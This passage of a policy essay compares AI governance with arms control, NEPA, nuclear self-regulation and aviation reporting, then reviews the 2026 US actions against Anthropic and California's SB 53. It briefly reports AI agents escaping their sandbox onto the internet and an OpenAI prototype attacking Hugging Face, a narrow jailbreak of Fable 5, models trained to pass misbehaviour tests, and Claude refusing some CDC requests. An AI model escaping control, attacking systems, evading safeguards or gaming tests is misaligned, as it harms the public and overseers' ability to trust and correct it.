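Arms control has a better record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. Under a 1968 treaty, countries without the bomb promised not to build one and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The treaty was only part of the reason, since West Germany and Japan could also rely on American protection. Countries that agreed not to build advanced AI would probably want something similar in return, such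 as a share in the benefits of other countries' systems.

Yudkowsky's proposal would also have to work much better than the nuclear treaty did. The treaty let five countries keep their bombs, and it did not stop India, Pakistan and North Korea from building their own. The world has survived this because a country can own a bomb for decades without using it. Yudkowsky thinks a single superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, so by his reasoning a ban with as many gaps as the nuclear treaty would fail. Such a ban might still be worthwhile to someone who thinks fewer and better-supervised developers would make a catastrophe less likely.

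### How an environmental review works

The National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, became law on 1 January 1970. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they build, fund or approve it. It does not forbid them to go ahead with a harmful one. Agencies use three levels of review:

- For a categorical exclusion, the agency finds that the project belongs to a type that normally does no significant harm.
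- An environmental assessment is a shorter study of whether significant harm is likely.
- An environmental impact statement is a full study, which compares alternatives and invites public comment.

*NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) describes how this modest procedure grew. Congress hardly debated the law and never discussed whether courts would review the studies. Opponents of projects soon began to sue, and a judge who found a study inadequate could halt the project until the agency fixed the study. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments wrote 423 impact statements, most of them under 15 pages long. By 2018 the length of impact statements had reached 1,703 pages, according to the Institute for Progress's *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* (2024). A former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency guessed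 that as much as 90 percent of the detail is there only to ward off lawsuits.

Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) found that agencies categorically excluded 91 percent of energy-related federal actions from detailed environmental review. But most exclusions cover minor work, so the figure is weak evidence about how NEPA affects large projects.

### Does the law favour oil and gas?

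Tabarrok wrote that NEPA has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, which is partly true, and for highways but not for high-speed rail, which is mostly false.

The oil and gas exemption comes from a separate law that Congress passed in 2005. According to the U.S. Code's *NEPA review* (2014), it creates a presumption that five activities on federal land qualify for a categorical exclusion. One is drilling at a site that was drilled in the past five years. Another is disturbing less than five acres, if total disturbance on the lease stays within 150 acres and the agency has already studied the site. Opponents can rebut the presumption, and several of the five activities qualify only if an earlier review or plan covered them. The exemption is meant for small or repeated work, and a new oilfield would not qualify.

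However, the industry has successfully defended its shortcut. GAO's *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that the law did not make clear whether the exclusions still applied in extraordinary circumstances. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages more federal land than any other agency, tightened its guidance in 2010. An oil and gas trade association sued, and in 2011 a court blocked the new guidance nationwide because the bureau had not followed the proper rulemaking procedure. By the end of 2016, Congress had still not clarified the law.

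Resources for the Future's *How Long Does It Take?* lists five federal bodies, including the Department of Energy, that also have exclusions for solar and wind, although large solar farms are more likely than small ones to need a fuller study. New highways are not exempt, and those in Bennon and Wilson's data spent an average of 9.6 years in review.

Bennon and Wilson followed 355 large energy and transport projects that completed a full impact statement between 2010 and 2018 and counted how many ended up in court.

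| Type of project | Share that faced a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Solar | 64% |
| Pipelines | 50% |
| Wind | 38% |
| Transmission lines | 31% |
| High-speed rail | 29% |
| New highways | 26% |
| All 355 projects | 28% |

High-speed rail and new highways were challenged in court about equally often. Solar projects were challenged most often, but their reviews were short, at 2.4 years on average. Bennon and Wilson think the two facts are connected, because private investors lose money while they wait and would rather finish the study and risk a lawsuit, whereas public agencies keep revising a study until it seems safe from one. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a later count that runs to 2023, found challenges to nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects. Such differences between samples are not surprising with so few projects of each kind.

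### Does it slow clean energy more?

The stronger evidence for Tabarrok is that fossil fuel projects rarely need a full statement. According to IFP, clean energy accounted for 60 percent of the energy projects with full statements in Bennon and Wilson's data, and fossil fuels for 24 percent. On the Bureau of Land Management's register, IFP counted 5 full statements, 211 assessments and 76 exclusions for fossil fuel projects, so about 2 percent needed a full statement. For clean energy projects it counted 19 full statements and 9 assessments, so 68 percent needed one.

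Much of this gap comes from project size. An oil well usually disturbs a few acres, while a large solar farm can cover thousands. Clean Air Task Force thinks the law is working as designed when large solar projects get closer study. IFP adds that oil companies have had decades to learn the procedure and lobby for easier treatment, and newer industries have not. This fits Tabarrok's claim that the paperwork hurts a start-up more than it hurts Shell.

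Others doubt that the law slows clean energy much. Resources for the Future found that full reviews took an average of 27 months for solar projects and 45 for wind, compared with 54 for federal projects of all kinds. Projects that went through a review made up about 10 percent of the solar capacity added from 2010 to 2023, and less than 4 percent of the wind capacity. NRDC's *Renewable Energy and Environmental Protection Is Not an Either/Or* cites similar figures from the law professor David Adelman to argue that federal environmental law is not the problem.

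IFP replies that the figures are low because developers avoid federal land, including some of the sunniest land in the country. It adds that developers fear a disaster like Cape Wind, an offshore wind farm in Massachusetts. Its developer won 31 of 32 lawsuits, but the delays drove away investors and customers, and after 16 years he had lost $100 million of his own money and built nothing. Most projects do much better than Cape Wind. Resources for the Future's *Most Renewable Projects Overcome Lawsuits and Move Through Federal Review Faster* reports that they usually win in court, and that 9 of 51 projects with full reviews were terminated. But a developer choosing a site cannot know whether its project will be one of the failures, and there is no way to count the wind farms that developers never proposed.

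NEPA probably burdens clean energy more than fossil fuels, mainly because of differences in land and experience rather than exemptions. Tabarrok goes too far when he ranks it among the most environmentally damaging laws ever. Bennon and Wilson think it has probably been good for the environment overall, though they accept that nobody can prove this.

The law has also given officials a way to favour some industries. In 2025 the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures that would finish a full review in about 28 days. They cover many kinds of energy, including geothermal, but not solar or wind. Since July 2025, the interior secretary has also had to approve every solar and wind permit personally, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US House passes permitting-reform bill; Senate still must act*.

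Repairing NEPA has been slow. In November 2026, almost 57 years after it took effect, the Senate passed a bipartisan overhaul of permitting and sent it to the House. CBS News called the overhaul "long-sought" in *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects* (2026). *Senate Advances Permitting Overhaul But Roadblocks Loom* (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026) reported that Democrats disagreed over whether it would do more for clean energy or for fossil fuels.

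How much of this applies to AI depends on the particular law. NEPA's requirements kept growing because its wording was vague and almost anyone could ask a court to stop a project over a gap in the paperwork. A rule that let any citizen block a training run because the developer's safety report was incomplete would risk the same problem. SB 53 is much less like NEPA because it does not require developers to get anyone's approval before proceeding.

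When NEPA holds up a wind farm, the delay harms the environment because an older and dirtier power station keeps running. A rule that holds up a more dangerous AI model instead leaves people using the existing ones, which is what many supporters of the rule want. The comparison with NEPA works better for rules that delay safety research, or that hold back a careful developer while a careless one carries on. The oil and gas shortcut is the more worrying precedent, because frontier developers could win similar favours long after a safety law had passed. Congress added the shortcut 35 years after the original law, when the public excitement of 1970 was long past but the industry was still paying attention.

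### Hostages of each other

Three Mile Island also led to the best-known example of an industry policing itself. By the end of 1979, American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its staff inspect every plant, analyse accidents, help with training and advise struggling operators. Each year the chief executives meet privately and see all the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The ranking gives them a reason to improve, since few would want to come last in front of their peers.

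Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation, and Trout also considers it unusually effective. American reactors ran at less than 60 percent of capacity in 1980 and at about 90 percent by the early 2000s, and plants that seldom break down are usually safer. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to this improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same years and some utilities faced new pressure to cut costs.

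Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, credits private initiative. He points out that no law or executive order created INPO, and thinks its inspectors, who had run plants themselves, were far better than the government's. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* instead credits protesters, new regulations and tougher enforcement. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), a panel that President Carter set up after the accident recommended creating INPO, so even its founding was not wholly private.

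INPO has also needed the regulator since then. It relies mostly on peer pressure, which doesn't work on executives who don't care what their peers think. Trout describes a case in which INPO got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Unlike INPO, the commission could revoke the company's licence. Research that Trout cites finds that operators kept regulating themselves partly because they feared stricter rules if they stopped.

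The other explanation is financial. Under the Price-Anderson Act, as Congress amended it in 1975, every reactor operator has to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the owner's insurance will cover. Devanney argues that operators realised after Three Mile Island that they were insuring one another, and founded INPO in response. But they had already shared this liability for four years without policing one another, so shared liability alone was not enough. The sums may have been too small to matter, since each operator initially owed at most $5 million per reactor for an accident.

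Ordinary insurance had not prevented the accident either. Insurance and inspection worked better together after Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own, began to require INPO membership and use INPO's inspections to set premiums. A utility that ignored INPO would then have found it very hard to insure its plants. Trout proposes a single mutual insurer for AI based on this model.

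Attempts to copy INPO elsewhere suggest that it is hard to reproduce. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said this would be in addition to strong federal regulation. The oil companies set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but they put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobbying group, whereas INPO does not lobby. A safety body inside a lobbying group will find it harder to persuade anyone that a member has failed.

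### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The United States set up a confidential reporting system soon afterwards. Pilots, controllers and others send accounts of errors and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and looks for patterns. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. The administration waives its penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, but not for crimes or accidents. As a pilot explains in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, individual reports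 stay confidential, but anyone can search the database.

The scheme is voluntary, but it works partly because of a regulator. Immunity is valuable to pilots only because the regulator would otherwise punish their mistakes. Government had been deeply involved in air safety long before the scheme began. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* traces federal oversight to a 1938 law and describes how investigators studied each crash to find its causes. When pilots kept landing with their wheels up, for example, manufacturers added an alarm. The article, first published by The Conversation in 2025, puts the risk of death on an American airline at below 1 in 98 million. Engines, radar and training all improved too, so that low risk can't be credited to any single measure.

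Reports help only if somebody acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records showing that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the same airport more than 15,000 times in about three years. AIN's *2025 Became a Reckoning Year for Air Safety* (2025) blames gaps that were "procedural, technological, or simply bureaucratic". OpenAI's failure to act on its warnings in June 2026 was a similar mistake. Aviation made it despite having a regulator, so a regulator does not guarantee that somebody will act on warnings.

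Confidential reporting is probably the easiest of these precedents to apply to AI. If OpenAI had reported its agents' escape onto the internet in May 2026 to a shared system, other developers could have checked their own sandboxes for similar flaws. Anthropic had its own hacking incidents that July. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, discusses a proposal to improve the European Union's rules on AI incidents by separating reports from liability and having an independent body investigate incidents.

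Near-miss reporting faces two obstacles in AI that it doesn't face in aviation. An AI company's account of a near miss may reveal how capable its next model is, whereas a pilot's report about a runway discloses nothing comparable. Lessons from AI incidents also go out of date faster, because developers replace their models within months, while airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

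*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), makes the most direct comparison. They drew eight lessons for AI, four from aviation and four from nuclear power, and concluded that industry bodies were key to improving safety in both. They think such bodies could do the same for AI by drawing on the companies' expertise. But two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, and the history of both industries supports including regulators.

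| What helped | Nuclear power | Airlines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small accidents to learn from | Yes | Yes, a great many | Yes for hacking and misbehaving agents, hardly any for biological weapons |
| A shared reputation | Yes, especially after 1979 | Yes, since crashes reduce demand for flights | Likely, but no accident has yet tested it |
| Few operators | A few dozen utilities | A limited number of licensed airlines | A handful, with others close behind |
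| A regulator able to shut a company down | Yes | Yes | No general licence to withdraw |
| Firms paying for one another's accidents | Yes | No | No |

Small accidents are the most useful, because people can learn from them without a disaster. Three Mile Island frightened the whole nuclear industry but caused no known deaths, which made it an ideal warning. Researchers now have many minor AI failures to study, but these may reveal little about much stronger models, whereas a valve that sticks in one reactor is likely to stick in another of the same design.

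AI companies probably share a reputation to some extent. Trout expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would turn the public and officials against all of them, including the careful ones. So far, though, the companies have had little reason to believe this, since the attack on Hugging Face led to nothing comparable to the cancellation of 100 nuclear power stations.

Frontier AI has fewer leading companies than nuclear power had utilities, which should make it easier for them to monitor one another. They could build on the Frontier Model Forum, though Trout thinks it has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO. But an AI model is much easier to copy than a reactor, since anyone who steals its weights can run it. Chinese developers would also be outside any American industry body, however well it worked.

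The voluntary programs in nuclear power and aviation differ from AI's most clearly in having a regulator behind them. INPO could report a stubborn member to an agency with the power to close its plants, and pilots report their own mistakes to NASA because another agency might otherwise punish them. The Frontier Model Forum has no such agency to turn to if a member ignores its advice. People who want AI companies to police themselves as nuclear operators did therefore have a reason to support at least giving government the power to stop a company that its peers consider dangerous.

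## How the US executive used its power over frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the US executive branch barred Anthropic from military work and made it take its two newest models offline, using laws that Congress had written for other purposes. Congress has not passed a law that lets an agency shut down a dangerous AI model as the nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor. Tabarrok and other critics had predicted that governments would handle AI erratically, put military interests first and favour the largest companies. The events of 2026 are the best test of those predictions so far, although they involve only one administration and mostly one company.

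### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

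In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that legislators did not foresee. On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to agree or be labelled a supply-chain risk and cut off from federal work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits, which would mean treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

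Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth, also on social media, announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal determination followed on 3 March. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the determination rested on two laws about the security of government purchasing, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

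Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that a model whose workings nobody can inspect might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic had grown more hostile in the press.

An army has good reason to avoid a supplier that might object during a war. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials they appoint are supposed to decide how the country fights. Amodei accepted that principle, but the Pentagon could reasonably think that a supplier with a veto over some uses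 didn't fully respect it.

The evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own model was much weaker. Once the Pentagon has installed Claude, Anthropic cannot see what users ask it, change it or switch it off. In court the government backed away from its claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of other AI models. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael told Amodei in an email about a new contract that "we are very close here".

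If the Pentagon had only wanted a supplier that set no conditions, it could have bought from someone else. Hegseth had told Anthropic that there were many other vendors, and Amodei had offered to help with the changeover. Security might justify removing Claude from weapons systems, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

### Two courts disagree

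Anthropic had to challenge the two laws in different courts because the 2018 act sends disputes directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The courts considered much the same facts and reached opposite conclusions.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Disputed wording | An "adversary" may "sabotage" a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Acts that "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it |
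| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that Hegseth had violated section 3252, which requires the secretary to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available before using it. The Pentagon's papers did not show that it had considered any alternatives. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the ruling a major victory for the company and expected the government to appeal. But Lin had ruled on only one of the two laws, and in early September Michael announced that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk,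 according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

The D.C. Circuit then upheld the designation under the other law. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view of the risk. The judges noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the best-documented case, which was mild, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version in 2025. It refused some of their requests, and Anthropic worked with them to fix the problem. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supports AI regulation.

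The main question was whether the 2018 act requires bad intent. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for any reason. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been worried about deliberate subversion by deceptive means. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a security risk just by being willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, shares her concern, though its members have an obvious interest in the matter. Henderson's argument is persuasive because a buyer can read and reject an open contract term, unlike a hidden backdoor.

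On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

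### What the ban did to safety

The Pentagon never argued that Claude might cause a catastrophe, and removing it from government computers probably barely changed that risk. At least nine agencies stopped or suspended their use of Claude within about a week. One was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons and paused all work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

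The indirect effect on voluntary safeguards is more worrying. Anthropic's two limits were such safeguards, and one was meant to prevent the kind of AI-assisted surveillance state that Wei Dai and RussellThor described. The government made it very expensive to keep them. In January Hegseth had also ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so a competitor with similar limits would have faced the same choice. Relying only on private safety efforts therefore still requires a government that doesn't interfere with them.

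Some groups aligned with each side of this debate opposed the ban. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers, and a group that included Dean Ball and Fathom. Ball had long feared that security agencies would try to take control of frontier AI.

Some cooperation continued despite the dispute. In April Anthropic gave government partners access to an early version of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Lin saw this as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. It could also mean that different parts of the government disagreed, which would make it hard for a company to work out what the government wants.

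### The voluntary order of 2 June

The administration's first general policy on frontier models was much milder. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

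The order President Trump signed on 2 June relies on the president's authority over federal agencies. It requires officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary scheme in which a developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

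The order's stated aim was to promote secure innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. Scientific American described it as a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach, but the order's opening lines suggest a smaller change, because they credit the American lead in AI partly to the country's refusal to burden the industry with regulation (White House).

Early access could help if a new model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals or power grids, because a month's warning would let the owners repair some of them before criminals can use the model. But the threshold depends on hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might fall below it. The order also gives officials no way to hold back a model that alarms them, and a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

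### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from most customers because of its hacking abilities, and had just released Fable 5, a limited version of it. The company had no practical way to check users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

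The directive relied on export-control law. Digital Applied (2026), an industry guide, describes it as an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence before giving foreigners a particular product. The guide adds that the government had never before used this power on a commercial AI model and had not yet written a regulation to carry it out. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation.

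The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and that the government had learned of their report (MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). A universal jailbreak unlocks most of what the safeguards are meant to block, while a narrow one works only for particular requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes this one as narrow. It consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

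### Was the government right to worry?

The government's case is better than Anthropic's account suggests. Only the safeguards kept hundreds of millions of people from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release freely. If one method got past them three days after the launch, others might soon follow, and nobody can undo an attack. Officials could not be sure how far the method bypassed the safeguards, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to play it down. A senior official also told Fox Business that the company had been reckless in its response and unwilling to deal with the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

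Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Outside testers and government bodies had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost all new releases. Some people who fear a catastrophe would welcome such a halt, but the government did not apply the standard to every company, so customers could switch to a competitor's model.

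The published evidence supports Anthropic's position on this jailbreak more than the government's, though much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The government's directive also did not match the danger. It targeted foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the same method, and it affected Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners.

The episode also shows the limits of early access, which was the main idea of the 2 June order. The US government had taken part in testing Fable 5 before its release, but the testers did not find the method that the Amazon researchers did, and another ten or even thirty days might not have changed that. The government and Anthropic also had not agreed beforehand on what result would make the model too dangerous to release. Without such an agreement, testing cannot assure a company that officials will accept the model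 afterwards.

### The models return

The government eased the controls in stages. In late June, according to DW, it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls entirely. Access to Fable 5 began to return the next day. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was now cleared for release to American organisations.

In return, Anthropic promised to tell officials when it found people misusing its models, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Reports of misuse could be valuable because officials can warn other companies about the same attackers. The promise on security risks adds less because Anthropic was already monitoring Fable 5 for attempts to bypass its safeguards.

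It is hard to tell whether the shutdown made anyone safer. It may have stopped some attacks, but it also took away a tool that people who protect computer systems used to find flaws. If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, attackers lost very little. The longer-term effect depends on whether other developers test their safeguards more thoroughly before a launch or become less willing to tell the government about weaknesses.

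The government also got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, this time by asking. A request needs no legal basis, and if the company agrees, there is no order for a court to review. Like early access, a limited release can improve safety by giving defenders a head start. But agreeing to a request from a government that has shut down a competitor's models is not entirely voluntary, and the public has no standard for judging whether officials asked for too much or too little.

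### A framework that outsiders could not read

The June order gave officials until 1 August to complete the voluntary testing framework. They met the deadline but did not publish the framework. An official told CBS News that it was final but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The White House had classified the tests and thresholds, but not the framework itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

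There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A detailed test of hacking ability could show attackers what to try, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score well without making it safer, as Kutasov and colleagues found with tests of misbehaviour. But the government could publish the procedure without revealing the questions, so that outsiders could learn who carries out the review, what happens if a model does badly, and whether a developer can challenge the result.

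In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had previewed it to selected companies in August and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The groups argued that secrecy would strengthen the biggest developers while everyone else worked without knowing what the framework said.

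After June, no developer can assume that officials will overlook its model, even though the scheme is voluntary and a small developer can in theory ignore it. A company that knows what worries officials can run similar tests itself, fix problems and plan its launch around the review. Otherwise, it may learn of their concerns only after telling customers that a model is coming. Open-source developers have even more at stake, because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

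Asking the largest developers for advice was sensible, since they know most about the models, but leaving out the others was a mistake. Even if this wasn't deliberate favouritism, it would help the companies that were asked.

### How the predictions fared

| Prediction | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Officials will act erratically | Strong. The government threatened to treat Anthropic as both a danger and a necessity, and shut down two models ten days after choosing a voluntary policy. |
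| Military interests will come first | Strong in the Pentagon dispute. The June measures were about national security too, but aimed at protecting civilian systems as well. |
| Large companies will shape the rules | Some. Industry leaders reportedly helped to weaken the June order, and three of them saw the draft framework. |
| Officials will use AI powers against critics | Disputed. One court found that they did, and another found that they did not. |
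| Restrictions will become permanent | None from the export controls, which lasted 18 days. The Pentagon's ban was still in force in November. |
| The government will take over AI development | None, although Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. |

Tabarrok's prediction that officials would trade long-term safety for national advantage held up fairly well in 2026, when the Pentagon penalised a company for keeping limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Landau-Taylor's prediction that a government alarmed by AI would drive the research for military ends has less support. Officials wanted unrestricted use of what companies had already built, and in June they held back a powerful model instead of rushing to use it.

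Regulatory capture explains only part of what happened. Anthropic was one of the three companies that reviewed the framework, yet the government's actions hurt it more than any other developer. A regulator fully controlled by the large companies would not have taken one of their newest models offline. It looks more like the government had no settled policy, and companies gained or lost depending on their relations with a few officials. This may be worse for safety than ordinary capture, because it gives developers more reason to please those officials than to meet any particular standard.

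### Would a better law have helped?

In its June statement, Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law whose procedure is fair, open and based on technical evidence. Anthropic has an interest in a slow and careful process, but its complaint about the directive was justified, because the directive gave it no written account of the danger and hundreds of millions of people lost a service within hours.

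The Pentagon's ban and the export controls caused trouble even though both relied on statutes. This happened because Congress had not written those statutes for dangerous AI models, so they contained no test of how dangerous a model must be before officials may act. Measures without a specific statute behind them, such as the June order, did less damage but also had less power to prevent damage.

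The two court cases show how much a law's wording can matter. Section 3252 names an adversary and requires officials to consider milder measures, which gave Lin specific conditions to check. The 2018 act uses a looser verb, and the D.C. Circuit read it broadly. But the same court emphasised that judges owe the executive "more deference" on national security, and they would probably show similar deference under a law on frontier AI, even a better drafted one.

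A new law also would not remove the old powers. The June order's clause on licensing limited only what that section authorised, so it did not prevent the export controls ten days later. A frontier AI law would have prevented that kind of improvisation only if it had also required officials to use its procedure when the danger came from a model's abilities. Tabarrok could reasonably doubt that a president would sign a law that gave up the older powers.

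The events of 2026 are also a problem for the private-only view. The government already had the powers it used, and opposing new safety laws would not have taken them away. Landau-Taylor could reply that warnings about AI make officials more likely to use such powers. What happened in June partly supports this, because Anthropic had publicly treated Mythos 5 as dangerous. But hiding a real danger from the government would be irresponsible, and officials could have learned of it from the Amazon researchers anyway.

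All the measures aimed at dangerous models also focused on who could use a model and when its developer could release it. They would probably not have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, most of which was carried out by an unreleased OpenAI prototype. To prevent incidents like that, a law would have to cover what developers do with their models before anyone else can use them.

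## What the AI safety laws and bills require, and who shaped them

California's SB 53 already covers some of what developers do with unreleased models. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a state official concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report it. Legislators had narrowed the law's definition of an incident shortly before passing it, to satisfy opponents. This looks like the regulatory capture that Tabarrok and Kokotajlo feared. Legislation tests their prediction better than the White House's improvised measures do, because drafts, amendments and lobbyists' letters show who asked for what.

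### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

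Most of the other duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

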